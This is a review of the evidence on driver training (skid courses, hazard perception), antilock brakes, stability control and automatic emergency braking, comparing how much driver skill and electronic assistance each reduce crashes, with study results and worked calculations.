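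Christensen and Glad found a similar result in Norway when they evaluated a course for professional drivers of heavy vehicles. They used three methods, and with each the trained drivers appeared to have a higher crash risk, though the increase was statistically significant with only one. They are confident that the course did not reduce crashes, but uncertain whether it caused harm.

Finland added compulsory skid training for learners in 1990. *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply a decrease in safety?* reports a postal survey of 41,000 new drivers, half licensed in the year before the change and half in the year after. About three-quarters replied. The course had no effect on crashes in slippery conditions, for men or women. The two groups may have driven in different winters, which could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

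The usual explanation for these results is overconfidence. In a second Finnish survey, of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads. *The role of experience and advanced training on performance* (Crundall, Stedmon and colleagues, 2014) cites an earlier experiment in which skid training raised drivers' confidence more than their skill. A driver who feels safer may go faster or set out on an icy morning before the road is gritted.

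*Measuring car drivers' skills* presents this as an economic model. Before the course, Norwegian drivers seem to have overestimated the danger of driving on slippery roads. The course reduced their perceived danger more than the real danger of skidding, so they gave up some of the caution that had protected them.

A small increase in speed is enough to cancel much of the benefit of skill, because skid training cannot increase the grip of the tyres. On a road where a car can brake at only 2 m/s², the braking distance is 69 m from 60 km/h and 84 m from 66 km/h, so a driver who goes 10% faster needs 21% more room to stop.

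Overconfidence is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Finnish drivers became more confident without having more crashes, so confidence is not always harmful. The survey argues that what matters is how drivers use their skills, and for what purpose. The Norwegian study found an effect only in men, which would fit a change in risk-taking but could also be a chance result in a subgroup.

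Drivers may also fail to learn the skill. The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV argues in *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* that skid courses are too short to make the right reactions automatic, especially since some are counterintuitive. That would explain why a course had no effect, but it would explain an increase in crashes only if drivers also believed they had mastered the skill.

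Instructors know about this risk and try to teach students to avoid skids in the first place, but students don't always absorb that message. *Conflicting goals of skid training* describes a survey in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in which instructors said that anticipating a skid was more important than manoeuvring out of one. Students who had just finished the course rated the two as equally important. Practising skids is probably more memorable than advice to slow down.

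Changing the course may avoid the harm without producing a benefit. According to SWOV's *What is the effect of skid courses?*, courses that concentrate on preventing skids do not seem to increase crashes, but people who take them seem less inclined to avoid slippery roads. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) tested a Norwegian course adapted to different types of young driver, such as sensation seekers, and found no significant effect on crashes or confidence. With 169 students, they could have detected only a very large effect on crashes.

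### Hazard training and limits on new drivers

Training people to recognise hazards should be less likely to backfire, because it teaches them what can go wrong. In *Young Drivers Research Driver2020 Update*, a UK transport department presentation, Ringsell (2019) calls hazard perception the only driving skill known to be related to crash risk. The link between failed road tests and crashes in Ohio suggests that other skills are related to it too, but hazard perception is a sensible skill to train.

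The Department for Transport's *Driver 2020 evaluation* (2025) is a randomised trial with more than 28,000 learners and new drivers aged 17 to 24. Researchers offered some learners online hazard training, and others a practice logbook or a classroom course. They offered new drivers either an app that scored their driving or help agreeing limits with a mentor, such as a parent. *Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports that none of the five measures reduced the number of crashes participants reported in their first year.

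In the detailed report on the learners, Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) compare 769 people who were offered hazard training with 925 who were offered nothing. The two groups had almost the same crash rate, but across the whole trial only 3% to 16% of people used what they were offered. If 16% of a group took a course that prevented a fifth of their crashes, the whole group would have only about 3% fewer crashes, a difference too small for a trial of this size to detect. The comparison group also had to pass the official hazard perception test, so most of them had presumably practised for it. The trial therefore shows that offering volunteers extra hazard training achieves little, but it doesn't show whether the training works for people who complete it.

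Learners who did use the hazard training passed their theory test in 1.19 attempts on average, compared with 1.37 for similar learners in the comparison group. The theory test includes the hazard clips, so the trained learners may have become better at spotting hazards. They may also have already been more diligent, although the researchers tried to match the two groups.

A compulsory test reaches the people who would ignore a voluntary course. Helman and Weekley say that adding hazard perception tests to the licensing system has improved safety, and so has graduated licensing, the system of restrictions that New Jersey uses. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of programmes for teenage drivers, finds substantial evidence for graduated licensing, whereas many evaluations of driver education found no safety benefit. Graduated licensing keeps 17-year-olds off the road at night and limits the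 number of friends they can carry until they have had more practice, but it doesn't make them any better at controlling a car.

Practical training can also reduce crashes. Glad found that a course in driving in the dark did so in the same Norwegian programme whose skid course increased crashes. Both effects appeared only among men.

Longer advanced courses may teach restraint along with skill. Crundall and colleagues tested 61 motorcyclists on a simulator. Riders who had taken an advanced course, which covered hazard awareness as well as control, rode more slowly in 40 mph zones than novices or other experienced riders. They also reported fewer speed violations. These riders had chosen to take the course, so they may have been more careful already, and too few of them crashed in the simulator to compare crash rates.

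### Handling an emergency and avoiding one

A driver's crash rate depends on two things:

crashes per mile = emergencies per mile × share of emergencies that end in a crash

A driver who handles emergencies better can still crash more often by getting into more of them. Suppose an ordinary driver gets into 10 emergencies in 100,000 miles and crashes in 20% of them, which makes two crashes. A more skilled driver crashes in only 15%, but drives faster and gets into 20 emergencies over the same distance, which makes three crashes. Something like this may be true of the racing drivers, although Williams and O'Neill did not count emergencies.

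Science Serving Society distinguishes between what a driver can do and what a driver does. Ordinary driving is "self-paced", meaning drivers choose their own speed and how much room to leave, so those with more skill can use it to drive faster or leave less room. Young drivers have better eyesight and faster reactions than older ones, yet in the US data the chapter cites, 40-year-olds had about one-sixth as many severe crashes per mile as 20-year-olds. Experience must account for some of that difference, but the full difference would be hard to explain unless people also took fewer risks as they got older.

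Bus drivers have less freedom to use their skill to drive faster, because their employer sets the route and timetable. Among bus and tram drivers in Helsinki, scores on a series of performance tests correlated strongly with crash rates. A study in Calgary found that bus drivers who processed information better in laboratory tests had fewer crashes at work. A British study found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. So skill does seem to prevent crashes when drivers can't use it to go faster.

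In the last few seconds before a collision, the driver can no longer choose an easier task. Better braking or steering should help then, even if the driver's habits make such emergencies more common. Crash records are therefore a poor guide to who should have control in an emergency. A commuter who has driven for thirty years without a crash may have avoided almost every emergency by keeping a long gap to the car in front, and so have had hardly any practice at handling one.

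## Braking and skid control with and without electronic help

On a paved road, a driver who stamps on the brake in a car with ABS usually stops in a shorter distance than a professional test driver can manage without it. On loose gravel, though, ABS lengthens stops by about a quarter. ESC can brake a single wheel, which no driver can do with an ordinary pedal, and cars that have it are in far fewer fatal single-vehicle crashes. But many drivers don't press the brake pedal hard enough for ABS to help.

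### How antilock brakes work

A braked tyre grips best when the wheel turns a little more slowly than it would if it were rolling freely. Engineers measure the difference as wheel slip:

slip = (v − ω·r) ÷ v

Here v is the car's speed, ω the wheel's rate of rotation in radians per second and r its radius. Slip is 0% for a freely rolling wheel and 100% for a locked one. On paved surfaces, grip typically peaks at a slip of about 10% to 20%, then falls as the tyre begins to slide.

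How far grip falls when the wheels lock depends on the surface. Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, list the grip of several test surfaces used by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On dry concrete, the coefficient of friction was 0.90 at its peak and 0.75 with the wheels locked. On wet asphalt, it was 0.85 and 0.65. On a wet, slick sealer that imitates a badly worn road, it was 0.30 and 0.10. Locking the wheels would therefore lengthen an ideal stop by 20% on the concrete and 31% on the wet asphalt, and would triple it on the sealer.

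A driver who locks the front wheels cannot steer. Friction on a sliding tyre acts against the direction of the slide, whichever way the wheel points, so the car keeps going straight.

ABS prevents this by repeating a short cycle several times a second for as long as the driver keeps pressing the brake. Huertas-Leyva, Savino and colleagues (2023), in *Does ABS ensure good performance in emergency braking for less skilled motorcyclists?*, describe the cycle for a motorcycle, and cars use the same principle. Sensors measure the speed of each wheel, and a control unit compares it with an estimate of the vehicle's speed. When a wheel's slip gets too high, a valve either closes the brake line, so that pressing harder has no further effect on that wheel, or releases some of the pressure. The wheel speeds up again, and the system restores the pressure in pulses until the slip is again too high. The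 driver feels the pedal vibrate and may hear a grinding noise.

A skilled driver without ABS can try to hold the pedal just short of the point where the wheels lock. But one pedal controls all four wheels, and they rarely have the same grip. Braking shifts the car's weight onto the front wheels, cornering shifts it onto the outer ones, and one side of the car may be on a wet patch. To keep the wheel with the least grip from locking, the driver has to brake the other three less than their grip would allow. Of the nine vehicles that Forkenbrock and colleagues tested, four had ABS that controlled every wheel separately, and the other five had ABS that controlled the front wheels separately and the rear wheels as a pair.

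### Test drivers against ABS

Forkenbrock and colleagues looked for a surface or manoeuvre where ABS performed badly, because crash records had shown less benefit than engineers expected. They tested vehicles from compact cars to sport utility vehicles in eighteen situations, both lightly and fully loaded. One professional test driver with 17 years' experience did all the driving.

With ABS on, the driver hit the brake pedal hard. With ABS off, the driver either did the same or, on most of the paved surfaces, adjusted the pressure to stop in the shortest possible distance while staying in lane. The rules favoured skilled braking because the driver knew when to brake and had six attempts at a skilled stop, compared with three with ABS, and only the shortest counted.

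| Surface | Effect of ABS on stopping distance, light load | Full load |
|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 9.8% shorter | 12.7% shorter |
| Wet polished concrete | 16.7% shorter | 23.1% shorter |
| Wet asphalt | 11.4% shorter | 17.2% shorter |
| Wet slick sealer | 17.6% shorter | 26.6% shorter |
| Dry asphalt, in a bend | 11.9% shorter | 19.5% shorter |
| Wet slick sealer, in a bend | 18.9% shorter | 32.4% shorter |
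| Wet asphalt under one side, slick epoxy under the other | 11.3% shorter | 11.4% shorter |
| Grass | 7.1% longer | 6.9% shorter |
| Loose gravel | 30.0% longer | 24.6% longer |

The first six rows of the table contain 106 comparisons, counting each vehicle once at each load, and the driver beat ABS in five. In three of the five, the driver's stop was 3.7% to 9.2% shorter. The other two involved one vehicle in the dry bend, where the stops with ABS were 11.4% and 22.5% longer than the driver's best. When the driver braked hard in mid-corner, this vehicle's ABS released the brakes and kept the pressure very low for the first few seconds. It was the only one of the nine vehicles whose ABS also measured sideways acceleration, though the researchers did not establish that this was the cause. Experts who complain that ABS once released their brakes in a corner may be describing a car like this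 one.

On the surface with unequal grip, two vehicles stopped in a shorter distance with their wheels locked than with ABS. But they also rotated and strayed nearly 3 m out of a 3.7 m wide lane, which on a real road could put them in oncoming traffic. With ABS, the driver kept every vehicle in the lane without difficulty.

Tests on the same surface hinted at how much braking skill depends on practice. Partway through the programme, the track's staff renewed the epoxy, which made the surface much more slippery. The driver struggled to control the brakes of the next vehicle, then did better with the one after it.

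*Brake Testing Methodology Study* (Johnston, Tijerina and colleagues, 1999), from a separate NHTSA project, measured how much professional test drivers differ from one another. Three drivers, with 6, 13 and 18 years in the job, made 648 stops from 100 km/h in three cars. As before, they had six attempts without ABS and three with it. On dry asphalt, the average stopping distance was 50 m with ABS and 54 m without. On wet asphalt, it was 55 m with ABS and 66 m without. The car without ABS would still have been doing about 41 km/h at the point where the car with ABS stopped on the wet road.

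The performance of the driver with 18 years' experience worsened the most when the researchers disabled ABS. The least experienced driver sometimes made no valid stops in a whole set of attempts, usually because a wheel had locked. Averaged over all conditions, the best and worst drivers' stopping distances differed by only about 5 m, but the gap reached 36 m in the largest car on the wet road without ABS.

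Three test drivers can't represent all professionals, and a racing driver might have done better. The cars were 1990s models designed for ABS, so with it disabled they may have braked differently from cars designed without it. However, the drivers were alert, braked in a straight line and were allowed to discard their mistakes, so they would be unlikely to do better when surprised.

### Loose gravel

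On loose gravel, all nine vehicles stopped in a shorter distance with their wheels locked than with ABS, whatever the load. ABS lengthened the stop by 27.2% on average. A locked tyre ploughs through the gravel, which slows the vehicle more than a tyre rolling over the top. From the test speed of 56 km/h, a vehicle with ABS would still have been doing about 26 km/h at the point where the same vehicle had stopped with locked wheels.

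On gravel, Forkenbrock and colleagues had the driver stamp on the pedal and let the wheels lock, without adjusting the braking. Any novice could do the same in a car without ABS, so the result does not show a benefit from driver skill.

The shorter stop also means less steering control. Engineers could let the wheels slip more before ABS intervened, which would help on gravel and lightly packed snow, but the car would turn less well under braking. Forkenbrock and colleagues defend the existing compromise because most vehicles spend far more time on smooth, paved roads.

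ABS sometimes shortens stops even on soft ground. On grass, it lengthened the stop for six of the eight lightly loaded vehicles but shortened it for seven of the nine fully loaded ones. One of those seven was tested on grass with standing water, where locking the wheels made its stop 30% longer. The tests on grass and gravel were done at low speeds, and the results might be different at higher speeds.

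### Ordinary drivers and a sudden obstacle

Most drivers in an emergency are not professionals and do not expect to brake. Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, recruited 245 drivers aged 25 to 55 and told them the study was about normal driving. The participants drove round a test track and passed several times through a mock junction where cars were waiting. On the last pass, when they were 2.5 or 3 seconds from the junction, a foam car covered with a life-size photograph shot out from the right and blocked half the lane.

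On a wet, slippery surface at 56 km/h, every driver without ABS hit the foam car, compared with 58% of drivers with ABS. On dry asphalt at 72 km/h, 45% of drivers without ABS and 38% of those with it hit the car, a difference that could be due to chance.

The dry result makes sense because most ordinary drivers did not brake hard enough for ABS to make a difference. Only 32% of drivers with ABS activated it on the dry surface, compared with 97% on the wet one. The average peak pedal force on dry asphalt was about 285 N, whereas the professional in the track tests used more than 667 N for a panic stop.

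Hesitation may be part of the reason. Mazzae and colleagues describe an experiment by Prynne and Martin (1995) in which painted figures of children shot out in front of 77 drivers. Sixty-six pressed the brake moderately and paused before pressing harder. ABS does not take away the advantage the racing drivers had at Mallory Park from braking quickly. It may even make a fast, hard press more useful, because the driver no longer has to worry about locking the wheels.

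Practice may also help. Some participants in the dry test had first practised braking and steering round a cone on a slippery surface. Among drivers with ABS, 31% of those who had practised hit the foam car, compared with 44% of those who had not. A video explaining ABS did not significantly change the crash rate on either surface.

About nine in ten participants said afterwards that the car pulling out had startled them, though around half of those in the dry test had realised it was a fake. The wet test had only 53 participants, so the 58% figure is imprecise, but the gap between 58% and 100% is still far too large to dismiss.

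### Motorcyclists with and without ABS

Motorcycles provide the closest test of skill against assistance because they are harder to brake than cars. Most have separate front and rear brake controls, and the rider must balance the two while staying upright. A locked front wheel can throw the rider off, so it makes sense for a rider without ABS to brake less hard than the tires allow. A more skilled rider should need less of this safety margin.

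Vavryn and Winkelbauer (2004) measured how hard novice and experienced riders could brake when they chose the moment themselves. Both groups braked harder on a motorcycle with ABS, after a short introduction and a few minutes' practice. The experienced riders averaged 6.6 m/s² on their own machines and 7.8 m/s² on the ABS motorcycle. From 100 km/h, those rates give braking distances of about 58 m and 49 m. The test motorcycle may have had better brakes in other respects, and the riders had just practised, so ABS may not account for all of the improvement.

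Years of riding seem to predict braking skill poorly. In *Emergency braking performance of motorcycle riders* (Huertas-Leyva, Nugent and colleagues, 2019), 13 people rode a scooter without ABS towards a mock junction in Florence. An oncoming car either went straight on or began to turn across their path, sometimes with a misleading indicator, and the riders had to brake as hard as they could if it turned. The two best riders averaged a deceleration of 8.0 m/s² and the only novice averaged 3.8 m/s², which at 50 km/h means braking distances of 12 m and 25 m.

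The correlation between years of riding and deceleration was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.43. With so few riders, a fairly strong link in either direction remains possible. Still, the most experienced rider, with 31 years of riding, called himself an expert and averaged only 5.5 m/s². Riders' ratings of their own braking and hazard perception predicted how well they stopped much better than experience did.

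In the 2023 experiment, Huertas-Leyva and colleagues used a similar junction to test whether riders make full use of ABS. Six men who had ridden large motorcycles regularly for ten years made 70 emergency stops from about 42 km/h on a dry surface. The best rider squeezed the front brake hard enough to keep its ABS active for 94% of the braking time, and his deceleration averaged 7.7 m/s². The weakest rider kept it active for only 10% of the time and averaged 5.2 m/s². From 50 km/h, he would have needed 6 m more than the best rider to stop.

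The weakest rider knew that ABS would prevent the wheel from locking. When he could choose when to brake, with no car in front of him, his deceleration rose to 6.2 m/s², so the motorcycle had not been limiting him. He was the shortest of the six, and the researchers suggest that the motorcycle's weight may have made him less confident. The study shows that a rider with ABS and a decade of experience can still leave a third of the available braking unused, but six riders are too few to show how common this is.

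Expert riders may gain little from ABS on a dry road. Huertas-Leyva and colleagues cite a study by Dinges and Hoover (2018) in which two experts stopped in similar distances with and without it, though they were braking in a straight line at a moment they chose. But an earlier study of one rider on several motorcycles found that ABS generally shortened stops on both wet and dry surfaces.

In *Motorcycle antilock braking systems and fatal crash rates*, Teoh (2022) compared motorcycle models sold with and without optional ABS and found that the fatal crash rate in real traffic was 22% lower with ABS. Some of the difference could be because riders who pay extra for ABS may be more careful. Still, ABS could plausibly help motorcycles more than cars, since a motorcycle often falls over when its wheels lock, while a car skids.

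### The puzzling crash record of cars with ABS

In cars, ABS did not bring the large fall in crashes that engineers expected from the test-track results. An early NHTSA analysis by Kahane (1994) found that cars with ABS had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads and 27% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. But they also had 28% more fatal crashes where the car ran off the road, which almost cancelled the gains.

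Later studies disagreed about whether that increase lasted. A 2000 NHTSA analysis of newer cars found benefits in most types of crash, including run-off-road crashes. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) still found more fatal run-off-road crashes. It estimated a net effect on fatal crashes close to zero and a 6% reduction in crashes of all severities for cars.

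Gravel cannot explain the pattern of run-off-road crashes, because Forkenbrock and colleagues note that these crashes happen most often on dry, paved roads, where ABS performed well. Misuse is a more plausible cause, since an NHTSA telephone survey found that many drivers did not know what ABS did and some misinterpreted the pedal's vibration. But Mazzae and colleagues saw no drivers lift off the brake in alarm or pump it in the videos of their foam-car test.

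Another theory is that ABS lets panicking drivers steer off the road. A driver who brakes hard and turns the wheel sharply in a car without ABS will probably skid straight on and hit the obstacle. With ABS, the car turns, misses the obstacle and may end up in a ditch. In the foam-car test, more than nine in ten drivers braked and steered, some of them violently, but only two left the road completely. Both had ABS, though the researchers could not attribute either case to it. About two-thirds of the participants had ABS, so it could easily be chance that both of these drivers did. The test was also too small and too slow to rule out that ABS occasionally has this effect at motorway speed.

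### Risk-taking with ABS

People may also drive faster because they trust their brakes. In the best-known study, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared similar cars with and without ABS at a Munich taxi company in the 1980s. The taxis with ABS had about as many crashes as the others. Observers who rode as passengers, without telling the drivers why, reported sharper cornering and less accurate lane-keeping in the cars with ABS. Taxi drivers have a financial reason to use better brakes to finish journeys sooner, so private motorists might behave differently.

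Smiley and Rochford found a similar effect among 80 people on a closed course. Those who had learned about ABS and practised hard braking with it drove faster than those without it, on wet and dry surfaces. This may be a fair test of how people drive just after being shown how good their brakes are, but few car buyers get that experience. In NHTSA's telephone survey, 65% of people who drove cars with ABS had received no instruction about it beforehand, and 18% of all drivers didn't know whether their car had it.

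The evidence from public roads is weaker. NHTSA researchers measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio and used their number plates to find out which had ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, had 12 commuters each drive an instrumented car for a month with ABS and a month without it. For the month without ABS, the researchers removed a fuse and hid every logo and warning light that mentioned the system. They found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance or lane changes. The method was sensitive enough to detect differences between younger and older drivers, but with 12 people it could easily have missed a small change in behaviour.

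The results may be compatible if drivers take more risks only when they know about ABS and have felt it work. In that case, training that teaches drivers to brake harder with ABS might also encourage them to drive faster. The Nordic skid courses may have had a similar effect.

### How stability control corrects a skid

ESC corrects a car that is turning too much or too little, whereas ABS corrects wheels that are rotating too slowly. ESC first estimates the path the driver wants from the steering angle and the car's speed. A car following a bend of radius R at speed v should rotate at v/R, so in a 100 m bend at 72 km/h (20 m/s) it should rotate at 0.2 radians per second, or about 11° per second. A sensor measures the car's actual rotation rate, and ESC intervenes if the two rates differ by too much.

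If the car is rotating too fast, the rear tyres are losing grip and the tail is swinging out. ESC brakes the outer front wheel, and the drag on that corner counters the spin. If the car is rotating too slowly, the front tyres are sliding and the car is running wide. ESC usually brakes the inner rear wheel, which pulls the nose into the bend. It can also cut engine power. It does all this without the driver touching the brake pedal.

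A skilled driver can correct a slide by steering into it and adjusting the accelerator, which is presumably why the racing drivers' cars at Mallory Park spun more slowly than the other drivers' cars. But no driver can brake only one front wheel with an ordinary brake pedal.

ESC cannot create grip either. Taking the 100 m bend at 72 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of v²/R, or 4 m/s². Packed snow with a coefficient of friction of 0.2 provides about 2 m/s². This limits the car to 50 km/h in that bend, with or without ESC and whoever is driving. Above that speed, ESC may keep the car pointing forwards and slow it down, but the car will still run wide.

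Papelis, Watson and Brown (2010) tested 120 drivers in a simulator in situations likely to make a car skid. Without electronic stability control (ESC), 30% lost control, compared with 5% with it. The participants were ordinary drivers, so the experiment does not show how much an expert would gain from ESC.

*Effects of experience and electronic stability control on low friction collision avoidance in a truck driving simulator* (Markkula, Benderius and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to comparing experience with assistance. Novice and experienced truck drivers came up behind an obstructing vehicle on a slippery road, the first time without warning. The novices collided more often, mainly because they started steering later. When the drivers repeated the manoeuvre, ESC reliably reduced skidding and loss of control, but the researchers were unsure whether it would also do so when the situation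 was unexpected.

The experienced drivers started the swerve sooner, and ESC kept the truck stable once the swerve was under way, so experience and ESC seem to help at different moments. A driver who steers too late may hit the obstacle even if ESC keeps the truck stable.

Crash records show a large benefit from ESC. Farmer (2010), in *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk*, estimates that ESC reduces fatal crashes in the US by 33% overall, by 49% for single-vehicle crashes and by 20% for crashes involving several vehicles. These figures include the effect of any extra risks that drivers take because they have ESC, so those risks have evidently not cancelled the benefit.

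Unlike ESC, ABS has a net effect on fatal car crashes that is close to zero. One likely reason is that ESC needs less from the driver. In the foam-car test, two-thirds of drivers on the dry road never pressed the brake hard enough to activate ABS. ESC can act even when the driver has frozen, or has caused the skid by lifting off the accelerator in mid-corner.

### The expert's objection

Some professional drivers object that these systems stop them from using everything the car can do. For ESC, the objection has a sound technical basis, because ESC infers the driver's intentions mainly from the steering wheel. A rally driver may slide the tail out on purpose to turn the car on a loose surface, while steering the other way to hold the slide. The car then rotates one way while its front wheels point the other, exactly as in an accidental skid, so ESC brakes a wheel and ends the manoeuvre.

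On a closed course, this can slow the expert down. It matters much less on a public road, where few emergencies call for a deliberate slide and there is seldom room for one. Ordinary drivers sometimes want less intervention too, because a car stuck in deep snow or sand may need to spin its wheels to get moving. Many cars have an ESC off switch for such cases.

The argument that skilled drivers brake better without ABS is strongest for straight-line braking on loose gravel, and probably on loose snow. It also held in the dry bend for the one vehicle whose ABS released the brakes, but that was a fault in that particular design. On dry asphalt, an expert rider may brake about as well without ABS as with it. On wet roads, and where one side of the car had less grip than the other, the professionals in NHTSA's tests did clearly worse without ABS, even with six attempts.

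Even on gravel, an expert can't use this knowledge once the emergency has begun. Pressing the pedal harder does not override ABS, because the valves limit the pressure at the wheels. The driver would have to switch ABS off beforehand and remember to switch it back on where the gravel ends. On wet asphalt, forgetting would add about 13% to the stopping distance of a lightly loaded car, even for a driver as good as NHTSA's professional. An ordinary driver would probably lock the wheels and lose the steering as well.

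## Automatic emergency braking and lane keeping

ABS works only when the driver is already braking, but AEB and lane keeping can act when the driver has done nothing. Cars with AEB run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it, and the reduction is nearly as large for middle-aged drivers as for the youngest. AEB sometimes brakes by mistake, but this seems to cause few crashes compared with the number AEB prevents. Lane keeping prevents only about 5% of the crashes in which a single car leaves the road.

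### How AEB works

AEB monitors the road with radar, a camera or both. Radar measures an object's distance and closing speed directly, while a camera is better at telling a car from a road sign. Software then predicts the car's path and identifies any object in it. This is harder on a bend, where a car parked at the roadside may be straight ahead.

The system repeatedly calculates the time to collision, and most designs respond in stages as that time falls. The thresholds vary between manufacturers. The 2009 Mercedes-Benz E-Class warned the driver at about 2.6 seconds, braked with about 40% of the available force at 1.6 seconds, and braked fully at 0.6 seconds.

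Suppose a driver is looking at a phone while approaching a stationary car at 72 km/h (20 m/s). With those thresholds, partial braking at 4 m/s² and full braking at 8 m/s², the emergency unfolds as follows.

| Stage | Time since warning | Distance to the obstacle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0 s | 52 m | 72 km/h |
| Partial braking starts | 1.0 s | 32 m | 72 km/h |
| Full braking starts | 2.3 s | 9 m | 53 km/h |
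| Impact | 3.1 s | 0 m | 31 km/h |

The car still crashes, but with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 72 km/h. Without the partial braking, it would have hit the obstacle at 52 km/h. The warning alone might have prevented the crash, because a driver who looked up and braked fully within 1.35 seconds would have stopped in time.

AEB can also help a driver who brakes too gently. US safety tests treat this as a separate function called dynamic brake support, which adds force to the driver's own braking. It should help drivers like those in the foam-car experiment who braked too gently to activate ABS.

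Drivers can usually override AEB by turning the wheel sharply or pressing the accelerator hard. The software treats either action as evidence that the driver is dealing with the hazard, and delays braking or releases the brakes. This allows a skilled driver to swerve around an obstacle or accelerate out of danger. But a frightened driver who stamps on the accelerator by mistake produces the same signal, so making AEB easier to override also makes accidental overrides more likely.

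### How many crashes AEB prevents

The largest body of evidence comes from PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). It combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 US states. Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) had 49% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%). The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. Pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes into pedestrians, cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs by 9%.

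PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses the same data to break down the reductions by the worst injury in each crash. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| System | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 49% (49 to 50) | 55% (54 to 57) | 42% (36 to 47) |
| Pedestrian AEB | 9% (4 to 13), injury crashes only | 8% (2 to 13) | 10% (2 to 18) |
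| Lane keeping | 5% (3 to 7) | 9% (5 to 13) | No clear reduction |
| Lane keeping with lane centring | 4% (1 to 7) | 11% (5 to 16) | 12% (1 to 21) |

AEB probably reduces injuries more than crashes overall because it slows cars that it cannot stop. A collision at 31 km/h instead of 72 km/h still counts as a crash, but the people in it may escape serious injury. The reduction is smaller for fatal and serious crashes, and PARTS suggests that this is because they more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB may not be designed to handle.

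A University of Michigan study of General Motors cars reached a similar figure. According to CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026), AEB reduced injury crashes by 57% and lane keeping reduced them by 14%. The agreement is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent, because General Motors also supplies data to PARTS and researchers from the same Michigan institute advised on the PARTS work.

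The small effect of pedestrian AEB may be partly due to pedestrians appearing too late for the car to stop. Even with instant detection and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop only if the pedestrian is visible at least 0.87 seconds before the car would otherwise hit them. Someone who steps out from behind a van may leave less time than that. In its 2026 report, PARTS found that 29% of the cars that hit people aged 15 to 19 had pedestrian AEB, compared with 24% of those that hit people aged 20 to 64. PARTS suggests that teenagers may take more risks and appear later to the sensors. But the share was also 29% for people aged 65 and over, who seem less likely to dash into the road.

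### Could something else explain the reduction?

People who choose a car with AEB may already be more careful, and they tend to be older. According to PARTS, among drivers whose car was hit from behind (the usual comparison group), 45% of those aged 75 or more had AEB, compared with 34% of those under 25.

The published 49% already allows for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the model year and other factors, but PARTS did not directly measure how cautious drivers were. Drivers who always leave a long gap rarely hit the car ahead, so if they favour cars with AEB, part of the 49% is due to their driving rather than to AEB.

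Government test results are some evidence against this explanation. PARTS found smaller crash reductions for models whose AEB had failed the US performance criteria. If careful owners accounted for most of the benefit, the quality of the braking system should matter little. But cars that fail the tests may also attract different buyers, which could explain the smaller reductions.

Almost all recent cars have AEB, so PARTS had to estimate how they would have performed without it. It measured how crash rates changed between model years 2015 and 2019 among cars without AEB, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it from the apparent benefit in later cars. Differences between buyers who choose AEB and those who don't should matter less once it is standard, but the rise to 52% depends on the assumption that the trend continued.

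Police records miss many minor crashes, so a serious collision that AEB reduces to an unreported bump appears in the data as a crash prevented. Insurance claims capture some of these bumps. Roads & Bridges' *Which Driver Assistance Features Are Actually Reducing Crashes?* describes an analysis of newer Mazdas in which more advanced assistance packages greatly reduced claims for property damage and injuries. Repairs cost more, because a damaged bumper may now contain sensors.

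Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had a collision warning, so the 49% measures the two together. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues had examined forward collision warning as well as AEB, but few newer models have the warning alone. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that a warning alone reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 27%, and a warning with AEB by 50%. If those figures are right, automatic braking prevents about a third of the crashes that remain after the warning.

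Around half of the combined benefit would then come from alerting drivers, who brake or steer in time themselves. This fits Markkula and colleagues' finding that drivers brake quickly once they look up.

### Whether experienced drivers gain less

The January 2025 study estimated that AEB gave a reduction of 52% for drivers under 25 and 50% for those aged 25 to 64. Up to retirement age, then, there is little sign that the benefit shrinks as drivers gain experience, which would be expected if AEB mainly made up for poor skills. The reduction was smaller for older drivers, who have had the most years to practise.

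Groups with similar percentages can have very different numbers of crashes to begin with. The table below again uses struck-from-behind crashes as a rough measure of exposure to traffic. The last two columns are calculated by combining counts from the 2026 PARTS report with the earlier percentages.

| Driver's age | Crash reduction with AEB | Crashes into the vehicle ahead per 100 times struck, without AEB | Crashes AEB would prevent |
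|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 52% | 174 | 91 |
| 25 to 64 | 50% | 75 | 37 |
| 65 to 74 | 42% | 60 | 25 |
| 75 and over | 35% | 89 | 32 |

Young drivers gain the most in absolute terms because they run into other cars more often. For drivers aged 35 to 54, AEB would prevent about 33 crashes on the same scale, roughly a third as many as for those under 25. The comparison is rough, since drivers who brake abruptly may be struck more often. But in both age groups, AEB prevents about half of the crashes in which the driver runs into another car, which suggests that experienced drivers still have crashes it can prevent.

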